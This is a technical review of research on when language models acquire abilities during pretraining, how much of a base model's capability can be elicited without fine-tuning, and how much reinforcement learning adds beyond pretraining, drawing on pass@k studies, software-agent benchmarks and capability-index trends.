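
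Of the 91 tasks, 38 combined simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then writing it in capitals. Models usually learned the combined task after its parts. Liu and colleagues could also predict a combined task's scores throughout training fairly well by comparing its internal representation with those of other tasks. A consistent order is compatible with random timing in individual models, because luck can make a model learn a skill earlier or later without changing the skill's usual place in a long sequence. However, the order was consistent only when the researchers counted a task as learned at a fixed accuracy, not at a fraction of each model's best score.

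### Smooth totals and abrupt components

Whether abilities grow gradually or suddenly depends largely on how many components a measure combines. Loss averages over every token, so it falls smoothly unless one new component, such as an induction head, affects a large share of the text. A narrow ability may depend on a few attention patterns and can appear within a small part of a run, sometimes after gradual progress that its score did not measure. A broad skill depends on many components that form at different times, so its score usually rises gradually.

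*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) counts how many of 40 writing systems the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model could be made to use after a very small adjustment to its internal values. The count was 4 to 8 after 6.3 billion training tokens, 19 to 22 after 16.8 billion, and 30 to 34 after 54.5 billion. Such counts also depend on how the ability is elicited. With a more flexible kind of fine-tuning, the model could use nearly all 40 even from the first checkpoint.

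Writing instructions for everyday tasks is a much broader skill. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores on a test of it for OLMo 2 checkpoints:

| Share of pretraining completed | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 2.61 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 4.74 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 7.10 |
| 40% | 0.96 | 7.66 |
| 60% | 1.51 | 8.39 |
| 80% | 1.49 | 8.84 |
| 100% | 1.59 | 10.43 |

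The larger model gained most of its score in the first fifth of pretraining and kept improving after that. The skill did not appear at any single checkpoint. The overall rise is clear, but eight checkpoints are too few to rule out a brief collapse like those in OLMo 3.

Even a broad score can jump if all the questions depend on the same skill the model lacks, such as using the required answer format, or if the training data change. The 1-billion-parameter model's score rose by only about 1.5 points during all of pretraining, but after mid-training it had risen from 1.59 to 6.39.

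## What base models can do before fine-tuning

Premise 3 is that a model's abilities are already present in the base model, before fine-tuning. Pachocki similarly writes that the other methods in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. The premise is hard to test because base models continue their prompts, so they often fail tasks for reasons that have little to do with ability. Researchers call an ability latent if a model has it but doesn't ordinarily show it, and elicitation means bringing out such an ability.

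### What counts as having an ability

Harding and Sharadin observe in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that researchers test models' capabilities without having examined what it means to have one. A reasonable first definition is that a base model has an ability if it shows that ability when given a suitable prompt, in at least one of many attempts, or after very light training. But without limits on the prompting, the number of attempts, and the training, almost any model would count as having almost any ability.

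One correct answer among many attempts is evidence of ability only if random guessing would be unlikely to produce it. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts, and is practically certain to be right at least once in a million. Random text would essentially never form a correct 50-line program, so a model that writes one once in a million attempts has learned something relevant. Such a model is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct program, because picking one item out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, which the checker has to supply. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore uses two thresholds for the chance of success. Below the lower one, success is practically impossible, and above the higher one, it is reliable enough to rule out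 lucky guesses.

A prompt can also contain most of the solution. In the earlier example of a ten-step problem, a model that got each step right 30% of the time almost never solved the whole problem. If the prompt contained the first nine steps, the model would succeed 30% of the time, but this would show only that it could do the last step. The solved examples in GPT-3's few-shot tests don't give away part of the solution in this way, because they come from other problems.

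After light training, it is hard to tell whether a base model already had an ability or learned it from the training examples. Even a network with random parameters will learn many tasks if given enough examples. One way to check is to train such a network on the same examples and measure how much worse it does than the base model.

A failure can mislead too, since a small change in wording may turn it into a success. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability by average performance over many questions and prompts, which must be clearly above a baseline and survive minor changes to either. A usable definition therefore has to specify:

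- how many attempts the model gets, and how well guessing would do
- how much the prompt reveals about the particular problem
- how much training the model gets, and what the same training does for an untrained network
- how well the result holds up on new problems and with different wording

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known version of premise 3, the "superficial alignment hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment, the training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

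"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Human judges then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

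This is strong evidence that a base model can learn to behave like an assistant from very little data. It is weaker evidence about difficult abilities, because many of the prompts were requests for things like advice, travel plans or stories, which have no single correct answer.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) used a prompt to make base models answer like assistants, without changing their parameters. The prompt, called URIAL, is about 1,000 tokens long and contains general instructions and three example answers written in the style of an assistant. OpenAI models rated the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 3.33 with a plain prompt and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's fine-tuned chat version. The 7-billion-parameter base model scored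 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below its chat version's 4.47.

Lin and colleagues took responses written by chat models and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position. On average, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank".

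These percentages overstate how similarly the two models would behave on their own, because at every position the base model was given everything the chat model had written so far, including any good decisions about how to approach the question. In a 250-token response, the remaining 7.8% is about 20 tokens, enough to change the course of a solution. Lin and colleagues say that fine-tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

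### Criticism from harder tests

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried URIAL on more models, including the base version of GPT-4. They used MT-Bench, which scores a first answer and a follow-up out of 10. With URIAL, the base model scored 7.96 on first answers and 5.04 on follow-ups, compared with 8.96 and 9.03 for the finished model.

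Part of the gap came from the prompt, whose examples contained no follow-up questions. Adding some raised the follow-up score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the fine-tuned version's 7.73. The method of picking tokens also mattered. With URIAL's settings, which always take the most probable token and discourage repetition, a Mistral base model scored about 6.6 on first answers without examples and 7.0 with them.

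A more serious problem is that preference ratings, like those used to evaluate LIMA and URIAL, can favor an assistant's style even when the answers are wrong. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 worked math problems from GSM8K. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time.

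Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added thousands more. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is an oversimplification at best. Their results contradict the claim that a handful of examples is enough for any task, but they don't show that fine-tuning created the ability to reason about numbers, since 1,000 school problems would be far too few to teach that to an untrained network.

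*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by retraining only a model's output layer. This made the model's answers safer but left a large gap in mathematics and truthfulness. The result depends on a narrow definition of "superficial", because an ability that this method doesn't bring out might be easy to bring out another way.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

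*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing all these methods by the length in bits of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, and its length measures how much information the adaptation adds. Under this definition, premise 3 means that a short program is enough to get a high score from a base model on many tasks that would need a very long program without the model.

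Without adaptation, three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), about as much information as a short paragraph, brought the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to 72.2%. This experiment, like most of the others, used a checkpoint from the end of the first stage of pretraining, so the result doesn't depend on mid-training. With the same methods, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 reached 67.6%, while a version with random parameters never got above 1.1%.

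Higher scores took much more information. Before post-training, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best GSM8K score of 58.4% only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After post-training, it reached 82.8% with short programs. The post-training data included GSM8K's own practice problems, which probably explains some of the difference, but none of the methods could get the base model to 82.8%. Shorter or better programs may exist, because there is no general way to find the shortest one.

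*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) measures how much a model absorbs during fine-tuning. It takes the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, subtracts the fine-tuned model's loss on new examples, and adds up the differences. Suppose the loss starts at 4 bits per answer and ends at 1. If it drops after 20 examples, the model has absorbed about 60 bits, which suggests elicitation. If it falls steadily over 10,000 examples, the total is about 15,000 bits, which looks more like teaching.

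Before fine-tuning, a model with a latent ability can score the same as a model without it, so the difference appears only during fine-tuning. Even then, rapid early improvement may not mean the model already had the ability, because a model that is learning only the answer format also improves quickly at first.

### Running base models as software agents

A software agent may need dozens of steps to finish a task, compared with a few lines of working for a school mathematics problem. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) says the standard test, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 reported problems from 12 Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the problem is fixed. According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), the best score rose from 4.4% in the original SWE-bench work to 97% by September 2026.

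Those scores belong to finished models. Agents run inside a harness, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output, and most harnesses expect a model that can follow instructions in a chat format. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, adapted existing harnesses so that a base model could do the same tasks by continuing a document:

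1. The harness presents the task as a text log. Headings introduce the model's thinking, and tags mark its commands and the computer's output. Base models have seen many documents of this kind.
2. The log begins with the first three steps of another model's attempt at the same task. These usually list or open files, and the researchers checked that they did not contain the solution.
3. The base model writes its next thought and command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the log and lets the model continue, for up to 30 steps.
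4. If the model tries to submit its work before editing any source file, or keeps repeating a command, the harness adds one short hint. If it then does the same thing again, the attempt ends.

The parameters never change. Qin and colleagues gave each of six base models eight attempts at every task, using two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands:

| Base model | One attempt, SWE-agent | One attempt, OpenHands | At least one of eight, SWE-agent | All eight, SWE-agent (tasks out of 500) |
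|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1% | 4.7% | 23.0% | 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.4% | 4.0% | 24.2% | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 19.7% | 41.4% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 21.9% | 33.0% | 46.6% | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 34.2% | 39.2% | 56.2% | 67 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 37.5% | 59.4% | 82 |

The better base models can do real software work before post-training. Fewer than one attempt in a thousand appeared to search the internet for a solution, so the models were not simply looking up the answers. The last two columns show why a definition of ability has to specify the number of attempts. Qwen3 30B solved nearly a quarter of the tasks at least once, but none of them on every attempt.

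Scores also depended on the harness, especially for Qwen3.5 9B. The harness affects finished models' scores too. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% with one harness and 63.2% with another.

### How far the borrowed opening helps

The borrowed opening is the most questionable part of the method, because it comes from a finished model working on the same task. Qin and colleagues tested its effect on 100 of the tasks. In a single attempt, Qwen3.5 35B solved 24% with no borrowed steps, 28% with one and 33% with three. MiMo-V2.5 solved 28%, 32% and 42%. Without the opening, each model therefore still reached about 70% of its three-step score.

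The opening may help by showing the model how to use the log, which is fair elicitation, or by pointing it to the right files, which is part of solving the problem. An opening from a different task would separate the two effects. The researchers tried a second set of openings written by another model, and scores changed by at most 3 percentage points, but these openings were also for the same tasks. They limited the openings to three steps because longer ones began to reveal parts of the solution.

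The text format made an even bigger difference. Qwen3.5 35B solved 33% of the tasks when the log used the usual format, but only 4% when it used JSON, a strict format for structured data. Someone who tested only JSON might have concluded that the model could hardly do the tasks.

### Base models compared with finished ones

Qin and colleagues also compared two of the base models with their post-trained versions:

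| Measure | Qwen3.5 35B, base | Qwen3.5 35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in one attempt | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Tests its code | 86% | 97% | 77% | 100% |
| Makes a valid new edit after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
| Explicitly submits its work | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |
| Ends without changing the code | 23% | 13% | 35% | 2% |

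The base models already tested their code most of the time, but they often failed to recover from a failed test or to finish. The researchers conclude that parts of the workflow exist before post-training and become more reliable afterwards. The Qwen3.5 results fit this conclusion well, since the base model solved 56% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, more than the post-trained model solved in one. The MiMo-V2.5 results fit less well, because the base model solved 59% in eight attempts while the post-trained version solved 74% in one. Post-training may therefore have added abilities that the base model did not show in eight attempts.

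The comparison is only descriptive because the post-trained models used the original SWE-agent harness and had no borrowed opening. The base models had extra help, so the real gap may be larger than the table shows.

### Agent records in pretraining

A base model's score also depends on what its developer counts as pretraining. Qin and colleagues followed one of their own models, with 30 billion parameters, through five stages of training. The first was general pretraining, and they describe all five as pretraining:

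| Stage | What changed | Tasks solved in one attempt at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Better text, questions and answers, instructions; falling learning rate | 10.15% |
| 3 | Agent-like records; context window extended from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | 27.30% |
| 4 | Context window extended to 128,000 tokens | 29.95% |
| 5 | Context window extended to 256,000 tokens | 30.65% |

During stage 2, the share of valid commands rose from 80% to 97%, so the model had largely learned to use the harness before it saw any agent records. But only 36% of its attempts produced a change that could be applied to the code. In stage 3 that share rose to 64%, and the model tested its work much more often. The stage 3 improvement was mostly in doing the task rather than in following the format.

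Stage 3 introduced both agent records and longer training passages, so the agent records may not explain all of the improvement. The stage 2 model had trained on passages of at most 8,000 tokens, and the researchers had to extend its context window artificially for the test. NVIDIA's experiments separate the two changes better. Singhal and colleagues gave one model 100 billion tokens of mid-training with agent records and another the same amount without them, then fine-tuned both identically. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with agent records scored 63.5%, the one trained without them scored 60.5%, and a model that had skipped mid-training scored 59.7%. The agent records accounted for most of the gain, although fine-tuning may have erased much of any difference between the base models.

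These records closely resemble fine-tuning data. Other models produced them, they use a chat format, and the loss counts only the agent's turns, as in supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA saves the best records for fine-tuning and uses the rest in mid-training. Its longest run included about 50 billion tokens of them, roughly 67,000 times as much text as LIMA's fine-tuning set.

Premise 3 is well supported for many tasks if "before any fine-tuning" means before the stage that developers call post-training, but this is partly because developers have moved demonstrations of those tasks into an earlier stage. The evidence is thinner if the phrase means before the model has trained on demonstrations. For Qin and colleagues' model, the relevant score is then at most 10.15% rather than 27.30%, and even stage 2 included instructions.

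Every stage includes some demonstrations, since ordinary web pages contain them, so a more informative question is how much of the training data resembled the task. This matters for the scaling hypothesis because a jump in score after the data changes is poor evidence of what more compute would do on the old data. General pretraining alone did bring some improvement, as the model's score rose by 2.23 percentage points over the last third of stage 1.

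### Testing models during training

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this kind of progress. Over the same part of stage 1, the model's average on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by only 0.25 points. Over the last third of stage 3, this average rose by 0.09 points, while the agent score rose by 4.35.

Developers can also fine-tune each checkpoint briefly and test the result. Singhal and colleagues did this because measurements on the base model, such as its loss on code and on agent records, did not track results after fine-tuning closely enough to guide their decisions. Their short fine-tuning run still used 33 billion tokens, and it predicted the direction of a gain better than its size. On a version of SWE-bench with several programming languages, mid-training added 8.2 points after the short run but only 3.7 after the full run. On SWE-bench Verified, it added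 0.8 points after the short run and 3.8 after the full run.

Running a base model directly takes less compute than fine-tuning it and leaves its parameters unchanged. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four of their base models on the same 70,000 examples and found that the models' ranking stayed the same. Four models are too few to show that fine-tuning usually preserves the ranking, and the weaker ones gained much more. Qwen3 30B rose from 7.4% to 19.6%, while Qwen3.5 35B rose from 34.2% to 37.5%.

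The main danger in safety testing is mistaking a latent ability for an absent one. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with little data or compute may be able to bring out a latent ability. A model's failure on a test is therefore reassuring only if the testers tried several prompts and formats, allowed repeated attempts, and fine-tuned the model at least as much as a likely misuser could.

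## What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

After post-training, MiMo-V2.5 solved more software tasks in one attempt than its base model had solved in eight. A gain like this could mean that reinforcement learning (RL) only trains the model to do reliably what it could already do occasionally, in which case premise 3 holds and pretraining sets the limit. It could also mean that RL creates abilities the base model lacked, in which case a forecast based on pretraining alone will miss them.

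Most of the evidence comes from RL in which a program gives each attempt at a problem a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward for all attempts at that problem and dividing by their standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, they score +1.73 each and the other six score −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all eight attempts fail, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

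The first explanation is initially plausible because RL can reinforce only what the model has already produced. But the model changes as it trains, so it may later find solutions that it couldn't find at the beginning.

### Counting success over many attempts

The usual way to separate the two explanations is to measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt. It scores 2% with one attempt, 18% with 10 and about 87% with 100. Another model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 60% with any number of attempts. The second model is far more useful, but the first overtakes it at 46 attempts because it has some chance of solving every problem.

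If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, the trained model should do better at small k, and the base model should catch up at large k. If RL creates new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead even at large k, at least for as many attempts as researchers can practically run.

In practice, researchers collect more than k attempts and average over every group of k they could have drawn:

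pass@k = 1 − (groups of k attempts with no right answer) / (all groups of k attempts)

For example, if 2 of 10 attempts at a problem are right, 64 of the 120 possible groups of three attempts contain at least one right answer, so pass@3 for that problem is 53%.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, programming and questions about images to compare base models with versions of the same models trained with RL. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion. They gave both versions the same prompt, without solved examples, which probably made the base models look worse than they were.

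The models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models on every test when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Another trained model was nearly 30% ahead of its base model at one attempt and still lost the lead as attempts increased. On AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, the base models could solve almost every problem that their trained versions could.

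During one training run, the share of training problems the model solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. With each, the trained model's single-attempt score stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so the trained model still could not reliably solve most of the problems that the base model could sometimes solve.

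Yue and colleagues did find a method that widened the range of solvable problems. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every k. This result shows that pass@k can detect an expansion when there is one. It also counts against the strictest reading of premise 3, since this kind of fine-tuning gave the model abilities it had not shown in any practical number of attempts.

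The programming and image results come from models that had already had some fine-tuning, so they show what RL adds to a fine-tuned model, not to a base model. The programming results are still valuable because a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Later work found the same pattern on easy problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems from GSM8K that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% on a single attempt. Much of the gain from short RL runs came from formatting, while longer training modestly improved reasoning.

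### How training can lose solutions

RL can make some problems harder for a model to solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes this to how rarely the base model solves them. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being right, there is an 85% chance that all eight attempts in a group will fail. The model may therefore settle on a more common but wrong approach before it is ever rewarded for the right one.

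Part of the loss might come from less varied answers. Yue and colleagues tested this by making the trained model choose its tokens more randomly until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced variety explains only some of the difference. Generating 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little, but the base model still scored higher once k was large enough.

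These losses are a fault of particular training methods and are little evidence of what RL could do in principle. They also make pass@k harder to interpret, because a trained model could learn to do something the base model could not and still have a lower total score if it lost other abilities.

### Lucky answers

The most common criticism of pass@k is that it rewards guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses will often include the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. A smaller language model checked the reasoning several times for each attempt.

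Wen and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RL. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended. On two easier tests, the base model soon found valid solutions too. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva includes physics and free-form answers, while the RL had used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

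They also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts use valid reasoning, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest reach it 20% of the time. Under GRPO, attempts with valid reasoning then score +1.42 on average and the others −0.16, so training favours valid reasoning even though nobody checks it. The argument fails where a faulty shortcut reliably gives the right answer.

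Other researchers have found less guessing. Yue and colleagues read the successful attempts at the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model solved 25, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, the same was true of five out of six problems. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports a manual check in which most of the correct answers were supported by valid reasoning. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a few disputed solutions can change the result. The checking model that Wen and colleagues used was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and it may have judged the base model's different style of working too harshly. Guessing probably inflates the base models' scores on AIME, but it can't explain why they also catch up on programming tests.

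Even without guessing, a model can get a high pass@k at large k from problems it solves only rarely. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is an average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, weighted towards low values. At k = 100, more than 99% of the weight falls on values of τ below 5%. A base model can therefore score higher than its reinforcement-trained version at k = 100 even if it solves no problem reliably.

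### Longer and broader training

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model given much more RL would eventually surpass its base version. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to find out, claims in its title that prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries". It suggests that earlier experiments kept to one subject, usually mathematics, and stopped before the model had explored much. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* reported new patterns of reasoning after training but also acknowledged that pass@k had fallen on some tasks. The gains were clearest on artificial reasoning tasks that the base model did badly on.

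Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because pass@256 fell as training continued in the run that Yue and colleagues followed. The choice of problems probably matters at least as much. Wen and colleagues also cite a team that found higher pass@k after RL at up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems.

Wen and colleagues singled out the questions in their own training run that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts. The model's success rate on these questions rose during RL. This is some evidence of new ability, but the base model may already have been able to solve some of these questions occasionally, since a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 27% chance of failing 64 times in a row.

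Nearly all of this research used models with at most 32 billion parameters, because RL is expensive. AI companies now train much larger models with far more RL, on tasks that can take hours. The published comparisons are therefore a weak guide to what RL adds to the best current models.

### Experiments that control every stage

When a base model is trained on much of the web, nobody knows exactly which problems its training data included. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. Each model had 100 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens of problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. The researchers then applied RL with problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if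 every step was right.

On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised the score on a single attempt but never raised pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, provided that the training problems were slightly too hard for the base model. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations worked well. It also improved the model's results on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved and which were not part of the RL training.

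A simple calculation shows why the length of a problem matters so much. Suppose that a base model gets each step right half the time, that RL raises this to 95%, and that steps succeed or fail independently:

| Steps in the problem | Base model, 1 attempt | Base model, 128 attempts | After RL, 1 attempt | After RL, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 12% | 60% | 100% |
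| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 36% | 100% |

On two-step problems, RL seems only to make the model more reliable, since the base model and the RL-trained model both reach 100% within 128 attempts, but on 20-step problems the same improvement looks like a new ability. The explanations that RL improves reliability and that it adds abilities therefore conflict less than they seem to, because reliability on short steps makes long tasks possible. This also helps explain how RL could matter so much for software agents.

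Zhang and colleagues also tested how much a model has to learn in pretraining for RL to build on it. They wrote the same kinds of problem in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. Pretraining covered problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only the simplest, two-operation problems in the other. RL then used both settings equally. If the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, RL failed to carry the skill over to it. With 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there.

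*Select and Improve* (2026) similarly found that RL improved the problem-solving methods its models already had and helped them choose between those methods, but did not teach them a missing one. The researchers fine-tuned models to reason forwards from the given facts, backwards from the goal, or either way at random. With RL, the models that knew both methods learned which one suited each type of problem. The models that knew only one got better at using it on longer problems, but their overall accuracy levelled off at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward reasoning. They made essentially no progress on the type of problem that needed the other method.

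Mid-training, which comes before RL, can do some of what RL does. When Zhang and colleagues split a fixed amount of compute between the two, the combination beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending most of the compute on mid-training and a little on RL gave the best single-attempt scores on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while a larger share of RL worked better on much longer problems. A company that moves suitable problems into mid-training will therefore have a more capable base model and may seem to gain less from RL, even though its finished model is better.

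These experiments can separate cause from effect, which studies of commercial models can't. However, the models were tiny and learned only one kind of problem. A large model has learned thousands of methods from its pretraining text, and RL might combine them in ways that aren't possible in a model that knows only one or two.

### How much progress comes from outside pretraining

Another approach is to estimate how much models have improved without any change in how well their base models predict text. Ivanov used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

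Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models, which have downloadable parameters and write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's ECI from this loss and the release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

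At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is 52% of the second, with an interval of 35% to 75%, so about half of the progress in these models came from something other than better prediction of text. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured the loss on web pages, code or a mixture of other text.

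Besides RL, the 52% includes the effects of better fine-tuning data, solutions copied from stronger models and longer reasoning when answering. It may also include some mid-training, because records of agents at work could raise benchmark scores without making a model much better at predicting web pages. The formula adds the effects of loss and date, so it can't show whether a better base model gains more from the same RL. The result also rests on only nineteen models, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed ones.

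*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Pretraining brought both to about the same loss, but GPT-4o has a capability score of 127 and o3 has 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to RL. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the two models at 128.8 and 147.1. At the rate of progress before reasoning models, that 18-point gain would have taken about three years, but the models were released 11 months apart.

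DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 make an even cleaner comparison, because both were trained from the same base model. Epoch AI scores them at 133.1 and 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points between models released less than a month apart. The gain is smaller than o3's, perhaps because OpenAI had longer to develop its methods and could use more compute. In both pairs, the later model also uses far more compute on each answer, which raises scores by itself. But models learn to make good use of a long chain of reasoning largely through RL, so the effects of RL and of the extra compute per answer are hard to separate.

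### The acceleration since reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for an effect of these methods on the overall rate of progress. It examined four measures: ECI, a mathematics index, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, and the research group METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted the results of later models.

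Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The trend was best described by a separate straight line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast. In the September update, the best models' ECI had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other line, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

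Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not concentrated on such conditions in RL. The three measures that did accelerate consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply. This pattern is consistent with RL causing the acceleration, and it suggests that progress in other areas may have been slower. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in pace.

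The timing alone can't establish the cause, because companies increased RL and the compute used for each answer within the same few months. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, so pretraining may account for a larger share of the latest progress than it did for the models Ivanov studied.

### Necessary but not sufficient

The ECI results can't show which of the two explanations of RL is right, because a benchmark score usually reflects one attempt at each question. The 18-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 could come entirely from problems that the base model would have solved once in a thousand attempts. Only a comparison with the base model over many attempts per question could rule that out, and outsiders can't make one without access to OpenAI's base models.

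The evidence supports a weaker form of premise 3. For short problems of familiar kinds, the base model usually can find the answer, and RL makes it do so reliably. For longer problems, the base model may have only the component skills, and RL teaches it to combine them well enough to solve the problem. In that case, pretraining is necessary for the ability but not sufficient.

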